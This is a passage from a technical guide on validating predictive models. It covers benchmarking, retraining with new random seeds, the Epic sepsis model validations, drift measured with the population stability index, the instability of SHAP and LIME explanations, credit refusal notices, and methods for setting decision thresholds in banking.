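A performance figure means little without a comparison. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) notes that logistic regression remains an important reference model for lenders and regulators. It compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets and found that the newest tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many other tables, did best on average. *Beyond IID* found that such models did worse than carefully tuned conventional ones on datasets of more than 100,000 rows and on groups absent from training. A buyer therefore still needs a comparison on its own data, even when the vendor uses the latest method.

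A complex model may perform only slightly better than a simple one. On later data, the new default model in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) beat logistic regression by 0.0078 AUC. It would correctly rank about eight more of every 1,000 pairs made up of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't. A lender with a very large loan book might still find this worthwhile, but it has to weigh the gain against the extra work of checking a more complicated model. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve accepts benchmarking against other models as a practical way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. Cases where the simple and complex models disagree most are also good candidates for manual review.

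The final test is to train the model again with a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting values or which records each decision tree uses. Nothing else changes, so there is usually no principled reason to prefer either model. If 5% of applicants get a different decision, their outcomes depend on an arbitrary number. A challenger should repeat the earlier tests on each retrained model, because models with the same average performance can produce different results on those tests.

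### Why equal averages can hide different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. They showed that these models can still behave very differently in use.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed used for training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

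A second experiment, on a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, suggests why this happens. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test. Most patients have a routine test in the morning, but doctors may order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. The time of a test is therefore a clue to who is ill, although it mostly reflects how the hospital works. A model can perform equally well by relying more on the blood results or more on the timing, so the training data do not determine which it will favor.

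D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 such models, using five seeds for each of three designs, and all performed about equally on the standard test. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, more for some models than for others. Two models that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time information, and so unable to depend on it, did just as well on the standard test.

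The same thing can happen in a bank. Suppose a fraud model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds before retraining and 800 of the same 1,000 afterwards. As few as 600 may be caught both times, in which case the retrained model catches 200 frauds that the old one missed and misses 200 that the old one caught. A report that gives recall as 80% before and after retraining would not show that the result had changed for 400 frauds.

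A stress test therefore applies to one trained model, and the challenger has to repeat it after each retraining. D'Amour and colleagues also found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so a model that copes with missing data may still fail on a new group of customers. Most of their large experiments used deep neural networks, whereas an ordinary logistic regression normally gives the same result whatever the seed. Other arbitrary choices, such as which of two overlapping inputs to keep, can still affect a logistic regression much as the seed affects a neural network.

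### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of an outside test contradicting a vendor's figures concerns a model that warns of sepsis. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent validation covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared those scores with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays (7%).

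At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33%, and its precision was 12%. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to examine eight patients to find one case, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a figure of 109 patients per case for staff who responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the following four hours.

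The researchers also measured what the model added to ordinary care. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had promptly treated many of the other sepsis patients, including 60% of those the model missed.

The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well against such a label by detecting signs that a clinician already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Epic disputed the study.

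The Michigan results came from a single health system, but the same version also performed poorly in later tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covers two county emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, recall was about 15% and precision about 8%, and the typical alert gave no advance warning.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The table shows their results alongside those of the other tests, counting each stay or visit once.

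| Test | Version | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

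The second version is clearly better, and its AUC is in line with what Epic now reports, so the 2021 figures aren't a fair basis for judging it. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Most of the second version's alerts are still false. The threshold needed to reach 60% recall ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy a threshold from elsewhere.

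Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour for anyone without a blood count, because those scores were unreliable. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the results in the table don't cover those patients. The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the tests and treatments that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Tuttle and Dutta avoided this problem because their hospitals ran the model without showing staff the scores.

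The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues' precision of 14.5% is for whole stays, but staff see separate alerts over time. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour, precision fell to about 4% and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. They then simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, and the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert could mute a later correct one. This result is a reason to test the model together with any rules that suppress its alerts.

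Dutta and colleagues found that the same model, tested on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used in training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

Other sepsis models also lose accuracy when used at new hospitals. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports that models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of US hospital records, had an AUC 0.11 lower on intensive-care patients in Berlin when predicting sepsis six hours ahead.

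### Drift and the stability index

After a model goes into use, conditions can change in two main ways, which can happen at once. The inputs can drift, so that the model receives a different mix of cases, for example because a lender starts advertising to students. The relation between inputs and outcome can also drift, so that similar cases turn out differently, for example because employers cut working hours and borrowers with the same recorded income default more often. If *x* stands for the inputs and *y* for the outcome, the first is a change in *P(x)* and the second a change in *P(y | x)*.

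Banks often measure the first kind with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores, or one input, into bands and compare each band's current share of cases with its share when the model was built:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{\text{bands}}(\text{actual}-\text{expected})\times\ln\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose the share of applicants in the low-risk band has fallen from 50% to 40%, the share in the middle band has stayed at 30%, and the share in the high-risk band has risen from 20% to 30%.

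| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 is no cause for concern, yet the high-risk band has grown by half. If staff review everyone in it, a lender with 100,000 applicants now has 30,000 files to review instead of 20,000. If the extra applicants all came from the low-risk band, the high-risk band would have to reach about 33% of applicants before the index passed 0.1. A challenger should therefore look at the change in each band, especially in those next to the decision threshold.

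The index also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. Merging the low and middle bands in the example reduces it to 0.054. With few cases, the index can exceed the limit by chance alone. For two random samples of 100 people from the same population, divided into ten equal bands, it would average about 0.18.

The index doesn't detect drift in the relation between inputs and outcome. If the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20% while the default rate in the middle band doubles from 5% to 10%, the index is zero. To find this drift, staff need to compare the model's outputs with what happened, which the Federal Reserve's guidance calls "outcomes analysis". Loan outcomes may take a year or more to arrive. Input drift gives an earlier warning, but it may be harmless.

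Rahman and Tabassum tested a policy that uses both signals. It does nothing when input drift is low. When drift is moderate, it corrects the probabilities if they no longer match observed default rates. When drift is severe, it retrains the model. Over nine years, the policy retrained the model once and corrected the probabilities twice. Its average AUC was 0.641, against 0.661 for retraining every year. But they chose the alarm levels using the same nine years, so a lender setting them in advance would probably do worse. Correcting the probabilities every year without retraining left the AUC at 0.608, because correction doesn't improve the ranking of borrowers.

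Some organisations also keep a fixed set of test cases and run every new version of a model on it. *AEGIS*, a 2026 scheme for monitoring medical AI, does this with 4,067 patients and rejects any version of its example sepsis model whose recall falls below 65%. It measures drift in new data separately, which is necessary because a fixed test set cannot show that the patients have changed.

### Testing a vendor's model from outside

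A vendor may withhold a model's code, training data or method. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this in its guidance but still expects banks to validate vendor models, monitor them and compare their outputs with outcomes. Staff can do much of this work without the code. The Michigan researchers, for example, needed only the stored scores and the patients' records.

With stored scores and outcomes, a buyer can test the model on later periods and subgroups, measure drift and compare the model with a simple one of its own. To change inputs, enter extreme values, check that scores move in the expected direction or simulate stress, the buyer needs a test environment that can score invented or altered records. Before going live, the buyer can also run the model on real cases without acting on its scores. The only test the buyer cannot run is the one with a new random seed, which requires retraining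 the model. The vendor would have to do that and share the results.

The buyer has the most influence before signing, so the contract should settle what it will receive:

- a test environment that scores altered records in bulk, and permission to use the results in validation and show them to auditors and regulators
- the score for every case, including unflagged ones, with the time and the model version
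- the exact definition of the label, and the dates, places and exclusions of the training data
- a list of inputs, with an explanation of how the model handles missing values
- the vendor's own results by subgroup and across several random seeds
- notice before any change to the model, time to repeat the tests, and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails

Some vendors will refuse part of this testing. A buyer with access to the test environment can still score the same few hundred cases every month. If the model is meant to give repeatable results and an identical record gets a different score, something in the system has changed, whether or not the vendor announced it.

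Even with good access, a buyer can't learn everything about a model by testing it. A buyer who can't see the training data may not know whether it included the test cases, which would make the results look too good. Baesens and colleagues checked for this overlap in their comparison, because foundation models may already have been trained on public datasets. A buyer also can't tell from outside how many other models would have matched the vendor's on the standard test, or why the vendor chose this one. Testing also covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. As with planted cases, a fault that depends on a rare combination of inputs could go undetected through many thousands of random tests.

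## Using explanation tools without over-reading them

Changing a model's inputs shows how its scores respond across many cases. Explanation tools are meant to explain a single person's score, usually with a short ranked list of reasons. A challenger can use the list to decide what to test, but needs to know how the tool produced it before treating it as evidence.

### What the tools compute

A feature attribution tool divides a model's score among its inputs. The usual basis is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to share the proceeds of joint work among the participants. The best-known software for estimating it is SHAP. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that a 2024 survey found SHAP among the methods UK financial firms use most.

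Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance of default from income and missed payments, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 16% or more. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and three missed payments scores 31%. To explain that score, an explanation tool compares it with the score of a reference applicant, here one with an income of £40,000 and no missed payments. The tool also uses the model to score an applicant with an income of £20,000 and no missed payments, and one with an income of £40,000 and three missed payments.

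| Income | Missed payments | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 0 | 5% |
| £20,000 | 0 | 9% |
| £40,000 | 3 | 15% |
| £20,000 | 3 | 31% |

The tool has to divide the 26-point gap between the reference and the applicant into a share for income and a share for missed payments. Switching income first raises the score by 4 points, and switching missed payments then adds 22. If we switch missed payments first, they add 10 points and income then adds 16. The Shapley value is each feature's average contribution over both orders, so income gets 10 points and missed payments get 16.

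For a model with *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum includes every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually scores only a sample of them. It also usually replaces the single reference applicant with a sample of past cases and averages the results.

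A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. The best-known tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, scores them with the real model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If one fewer missed payment would lower this applicant's score from 31% to 26%, LIME would report an effect of roughly 5 points per missed payment, while the Shapley value for missed payments is 16 points. Both can be right, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to this applicant's record, while the Shapley value compares the applicant with someone who has missed no payments.

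A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. This applicant would have been below the threshold with no missed payments (9%) or with an income of £40,000 (15%). A lender might tell someone closer to the threshold, "We would have approved you if your income were £3,000 higher." Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that customers may find such statements more useful than technical explanations. But a decision often has several counterfactuals, and the tool can pick the smallest only if it has a rule for comparing £3,000 of income with one missed payment. The lender's statement also assumes that nothing else changes. A customer who earns the extra £3,000 by moving to a new job may lose points for time in employment, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time they reapply.

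### Three claims that people confuse

An attribution of 16 points to missed payments is a claim about why the model gave this score. It doesn't show that missed payments cause default, since losing a job could cause both. An accurate explanation of the kidney injury model that D'Amour and colleagues studied might list the time of a blood test as a main reason, but changing the time of the test would not reduce a patient's risk of kidney injury.

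An explanation tool may attribute a loan refusal to missed payments, but the attribution doesn't show that the lender was right to refuse. Whether the refusal was right depends on whether the missed payments really happened, whether the law allows the lender to use them and whether the threshold for refusal is sound. A tool can accurately report that a model relied on something it should have ignored. A low attribution to a protected characteristic such as sex doesn't rule out discrimination, because other inputs may act as proxies for that characteristic.

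### Disagreement on the same prediction

In the best-known study of conflicting explanations, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Two were tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each and one of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20.

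For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. Some pairs of closely related methods agreed consistently.

The researchers also asked practitioners how they handled conflicting explanations at work. Of the 14 who had encountered this, seven relied on personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. In a separate exercise, participants often chose whichever explanation fitted their intuition. This is a bad habit for a challenger because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that correctly reveals a fault in the model.

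Researchers now understand the problem better but haven't solved it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities, as with the 5 and 16 points above. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, using the same inputs and reference. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of a credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked those eight quite differently. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP.

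A single method can also give different reasons for the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times on the same model and person, each time with a new sample of 100 past cases as the reference. For a neural network trained on a public dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading reason differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading reason stayed first in about 96% of runs, so the problem depends heavily on the model and data. The leading reason tends to change when several inputs have similar attributions, and it can change even when the model makes a high-confidence prediction.

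Agreement between runs is not enough to make an explanation reliable. When Hwang and colleagues condensed the reference data into a few typical cases, SHAP gave much more consistent results, but its top three reasons often differed from those it gave with the full training data as the reference.

Researchers also differ on how much weight to give agreement between explanation methods. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, while *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model. Staff can reasonably use agreement to decide which cases to investigate first, but they can confirm an explanation only by changing the inputs and checking how the model responds.

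### Interpretable models or later explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use models whose reasoning people can follow directly, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She says that such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

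Pérez-Cruz and colleagues agree with much of this. They warn that explanations can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether one is correct. But they argue that banning complex models could stop banks from managing risk better. They propose that supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and the ability to stop using the model quickly. They suggest tighter limits for models that set a bank's regulatory capital. The paper gives their own views and not an official BIS position.

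Much of the dispute is about how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, it lost very little. Logistic regression was 84% accurate on the defendants, and none of the three more complex models did better. On the German loans it was 74% accurate, against 75% for the best of the three and 69% for the worst. But the loan result comes from only 200 test cases, and the larger comparison by Baesens and colleagues favoured newer methods.

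Simple models are not always easy to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules at once, so a scorecard with 60 inputs may be too complex for people to follow even if it is classed as interpretable.

For an ordinary credit decision, it makes sense to start with Rudin's position and ask the developers to justify any departure from it. They should compare the complex model with the best interpretable one they can build, using later data from the organisation's own customers. If the difference in performance is small, the interpretable model is the better choice, because staff can read the reasons for a decision from the model's calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a compromise from insurance supervisors, in which a firm uses the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one.

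### Checking an explanation

The easiest check is to run the tool several times on the same case with different random seeds. If the top reason changes between runs, the challenger should report the range of results and treat inputs with similar attributions as tied.

The challenger then makes small changes to the record, such as raising income by 1%, and reruns the explanation. If the score barely changes but the main reason does, nobody should rely on the order of the reasons. How the developers record an input, for example as an exact age or an age band, can also affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this on 120 cases and found that the stability of an attribution is separate from the stability of the prediction, so a challenger has to measure both.

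Published stability ratings cannot replace this test. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rated LIME the most stable method on the German loan data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found it noisier than SHAP, and *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) excluded both as too unstable. The studies used different models and measures.

Changing the reference can reverse an explanation. Suppose we compare the applicant in the example with someone closer to refusal, with an income of £40,000, two missed payments and a score of 13%. The gap is now 18 points. If we switch income first, it adds 13 points and the third missed payment adds 5. In the other order, the missed payment adds 2 points and income adds 16. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 14.5 points and missed payments get 3.5, so income is now the main reason, even though the model and the applicant are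 the same.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. *RelShap* (2026) finds that the choice of reference data matters little as long as they resemble the model's training data, but skewed or manipulated data can badly distort the result. A challenger should ask who chose the reference data and why, then repeat the explanation with at least one other defensible choice.

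The most important check is whether changing the factor named by the tool changes the score. If the tool gives income as the main reason, the challenger sets income to the reference value, keeps everything else the same and scores the record again. Repeating this for factors the tool ranked low shows whether it underrated any of them. Some factors matter only in combination, so the challenger should also change factors in pairs.

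### Reasons given to customers

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the rule's official interpretation, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies equally to black-box models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that the duty remains.

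The rule doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. One of its examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed using Shapley values and illustrated the method with a reference applicant who was well above average on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should help applicants see where they fell short of approval.

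They also show how a correct Shapley calculation can produce an unhelpful notice. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk on the model's internal scale, but neither adds anything alone. Past late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would reduce the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

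Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also miss factors that matter. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

To check the notices, a challenger can draw a random sample of refusals, perhaps 200, and compare the reasons the lender sent with the model's behaviour. For each case, the challenger changes each factor to the level of a narrowly approved applicant, first one at a time and then in pairs, and records whether any unlisted factor lowers the predicted risk more than the listed ones. The wording also needs checking, because lenders often group several inputs under one standard phrase, which may not describe the input that mattered. If an employee made the final decision for a reason outside the model, even an accurate explanation of the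 score would give the customer the wrong reason.

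## Checking how decision thresholds are set

An explanation tool can show why a customer scored 0.08, but somebody still has to decide whether 0.08 is high enough to act on. A lower threshold catches more suspicious customers but also flags more innocent ones, so whoever sets it has to decide which errors to accept.

UK police chiefs raised the threshold on their face-matching software in 2024 and reversed the change a month later. The software compares a suspect's image with about 19 million custody photographs and returns those whose similarity score passes the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Raising the threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that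 returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs lowered the threshold again.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the same software, from a test with images of 401 people. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 91.9% of the people who were in the reference database and returned no false matches. At 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The test images were mostly clear, so the software would probably find fewer people in real searches. The system allows more false matches so that the police miss fewer suspects. The Home Office's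 *Summary* (2025) defends it on the grounds that it returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one, and that trained staff check every result.

Some organisations never choose a threshold, because standard classifiers flag a case by default when its probability passes 0.5. That default, like accuracy, treats false alarms and missed cases as equally serious. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that they rarely are in practice, and *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that missing a disease is often far worse than treating a patient unnecessarily.

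An organisation that chooses its own decision threshold usually starts from the costs of errors, a required recall, a percentile of past activity, or the number of cases its staff can review.

### The cost rule

Suppose that reviewing a flagged customer costs *c* and that catching a suspicious one avoids a loss of *L*. If a customer has a probability *p* of being suspicious, a review avoids an expected loss of *pL* and costs *c* whatever it finds. The review is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*, which means

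$$p>\frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs £50 and can avoid a loss of £1,000, the break-even probability is 5%, so the bank should review even customers who are 90% likely to be innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of this rule and notes that it can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Developers sometimes set the threshold by dividing the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a miss. If a review costs £50 and missing a suspicious customer loses the bank £1,000, they should count the miss as £950, because the bank saves the cost of the review. The correct threshold is then 5%. Using £1,000 gives 4.8%, which hardly matters. But if a review cost £500, the correct threshold would be 50% and the same mistake would give 33%. Elkan recommends measuring every cost from the same starting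 point to avoid this mistake.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. When positive cases are rare, developers often rebalance the training data, for example by making half of the cases suspicious. If only 1% of real customers are suspicious, a model trained this way overstates the odds by a factor of 99, and a customer with a true probability of 5% scores about 0.84. A bank that set the threshold at 0.05 would flag customers with a true probability as low as about 0.05%. A challenger should ask whether the developers rebalanced the data and, if so, whether they corrected the scores. Elkan gives a formula for the correction.

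If a model ranks customers well but its scores are not probabilities, the bank can use outcomes to set the threshold, by reviewing customers in narrow score bands and finding the score at which about 5% turn out to be suspicious. Flores and colleagues note that choosing the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent card payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 34%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%.

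The avoided loss is usually the hardest figure to estimate. A bank can price an hour of an analyst's time, but not the harm a trafficking network does with laundered money. Wrong flags also harm people outside the bank, such as a customer who can't pay the rent because the bank froze their account. Flores and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal, unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh those outcomes differently.

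When people cannot agree on a figure for the loss, a challenger can calculate the figure that the threshold implies by dividing the cost of a review by the threshold. If a review costs £50 and the threshold is 25%, the implied value of catching a money launderer is £200. Managers should not use the threshold if they would not defend that figure to a regulator.

### The yield of the added cases

The bank in the earlier example monitors 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are suspicious. It flags 2,000 customers, of whom 500 are suspicious. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 and flags 5,000, of whom 750 are suspicious. Recall rises from 50% to 75%, but precision falls from 25% to 15%. A manager who watches only precision might reverse the change.

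That would be a mistake. Staff would review the first 2,000 customers under either threshold, so the decision concerns only the 3,000 added ones. Of these, 250 are suspicious, and that 8.3% yield is above the 5% break-even. Reviewing all 3,000 costs £150,000 and avoids losses of £250,000.

Precision averaged over all flagged customers can also make a threshold look better than it is. If the bank flagged 10,000 customers and caught 900, precision would be 9%, still above 5%. But the last 5,000 customers would include only 150 suspicious ones, or 3%, and reviewing them would cost £100,000 more than it saved.

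The table shows where each of the four methods might put the threshold for this bank. The yield column covers only the customers not already counted in the row above, and the net benefit is the avoided losses minus the cost of all reviews.

| Method | Rule | Flagged | Suspicious | Precision | Yield of added cases | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Top 1% of scores | 1,000 | 320 | 32% | 32% | £270,000 |
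| Capacity | 2,000 reviews a month | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 18% | £400,000 |
| Costs | Probability of 5% or more | 5,000 | 750 | 15% | 8.3% | £500,000 |
| Required recall | At least 90% | 10,000 | 900 | 9% | 3% | £400,000 |

The cost rule gives the highest net benefit because the table calculates net benefit from the same costs as the rule. If a catch were really worth £2,000, the break-even would be 2.5%, and the last 5,000 reviews would cover their cost.

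The 8.3% is an average over 3,000 customers. If the probabilities are calibrated, the rate among the lowest-scoring of them should still be about 5%. A challenger should divide the added cases into narrower score bands, because a good result for the highest-scoring 1,000 can hide a poor one for the lowest-scoring 1,000.

### Required recall, percentiles and capacity

A required recall suits risks that an organisation can't put a price on but is determined not to miss. It states the aim directly, and a board can understand it. However, it sets no limit on false alerts, and the recall figure may be wrong. Suppose the bank tests a higher threshold on the 500 suspicious customers it already knows about and still catches 450 of them, a measured recall of 90%. If the bank had already missed another 500 suspicious customers, who all score below the old threshold and therefore below the new one,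 true recall is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%.

Some developers instead set the threshold to achieve a chosen precision. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) sets its main threshold to achieve 90% precision, and an alternative to limit the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions. It states that the system needs recalibrating on real transactions before anyone decides to deploy it. High precision reduces fruitless reviews, but for the bank in the table, a 90% requirement would exclude most of the customers worth reviewing, because precision is only 32% even among the top 1,000.

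A percentile threshold flags the most unusual activity, such as cash deposits above the 99th percentile for similar customers. It needs neither labels nor cost estimates, which makes it useful for a new rule. But it flags the same share of customers however many of them are suspicious. If money laundering doubled and the bank recalculated the percentile on the new data, the threshold would rise and the number of alerts would stay the same. If the bank never recalculated it, inflation would gradually push ordinary customers above the threshold. An extremely high threshold, like some of HSBC's, can also mean that a rule rarely produces an alert.

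A capacity threshold flags as many cases as staff can review. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that can be made one by one from those that share a fixed quota, such as intensive-care beds. A hospital with ten free beds has to pick ten patients, whatever their probabilities. A bank's review team faces a similar limit this month, because flagging more cases than it can review has no benefit. But the bank can hire more people. In the example, an analyst who reviews 100 of the added files a month costs £5,000 and avoids losses of about £8,300.

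With a fixed quota of alerts, the effective threshold also depends on other customers' scores. In a month with twice as many suspicious customers, a score that would have raised an alert the month before may no longer do so. A challenger should first ask what threshold the risk would justify, then how many cases staff can review. If staff can't review every case above that threshold, a named manager should either accept the risk in writing or pay for more reviewers.

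### Testing above and below the threshold

Reviewers can check whether a threshold is set correctly by examining cases on both sides of it. Above-threshold testing measures the yield of the lowest-scoring alerts. If the yield is well below break-even, the organisation can consider raising the threshold. Below-threshold testing measures the yield of a sample of unflagged cases, usually those just under the threshold. If the yield is above break-even, the threshold is too high.

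The same analysts should review the flagged and unflagged cases in mixed order, without knowing which are which. An analyst who knows that the system did not flag a case may expect to find nothing and stop looking sooner.

A modest sample of cases near the threshold is often enough to decide whether to move it. Suppose that, before lowering its threshold, the bank had spent £10,000 reviewing 200 of the 3,000 customers just below it and found 16 suspicious, or 8%. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 13%, so lowering the threshold to include all 3,000 would probably be worthwhile.

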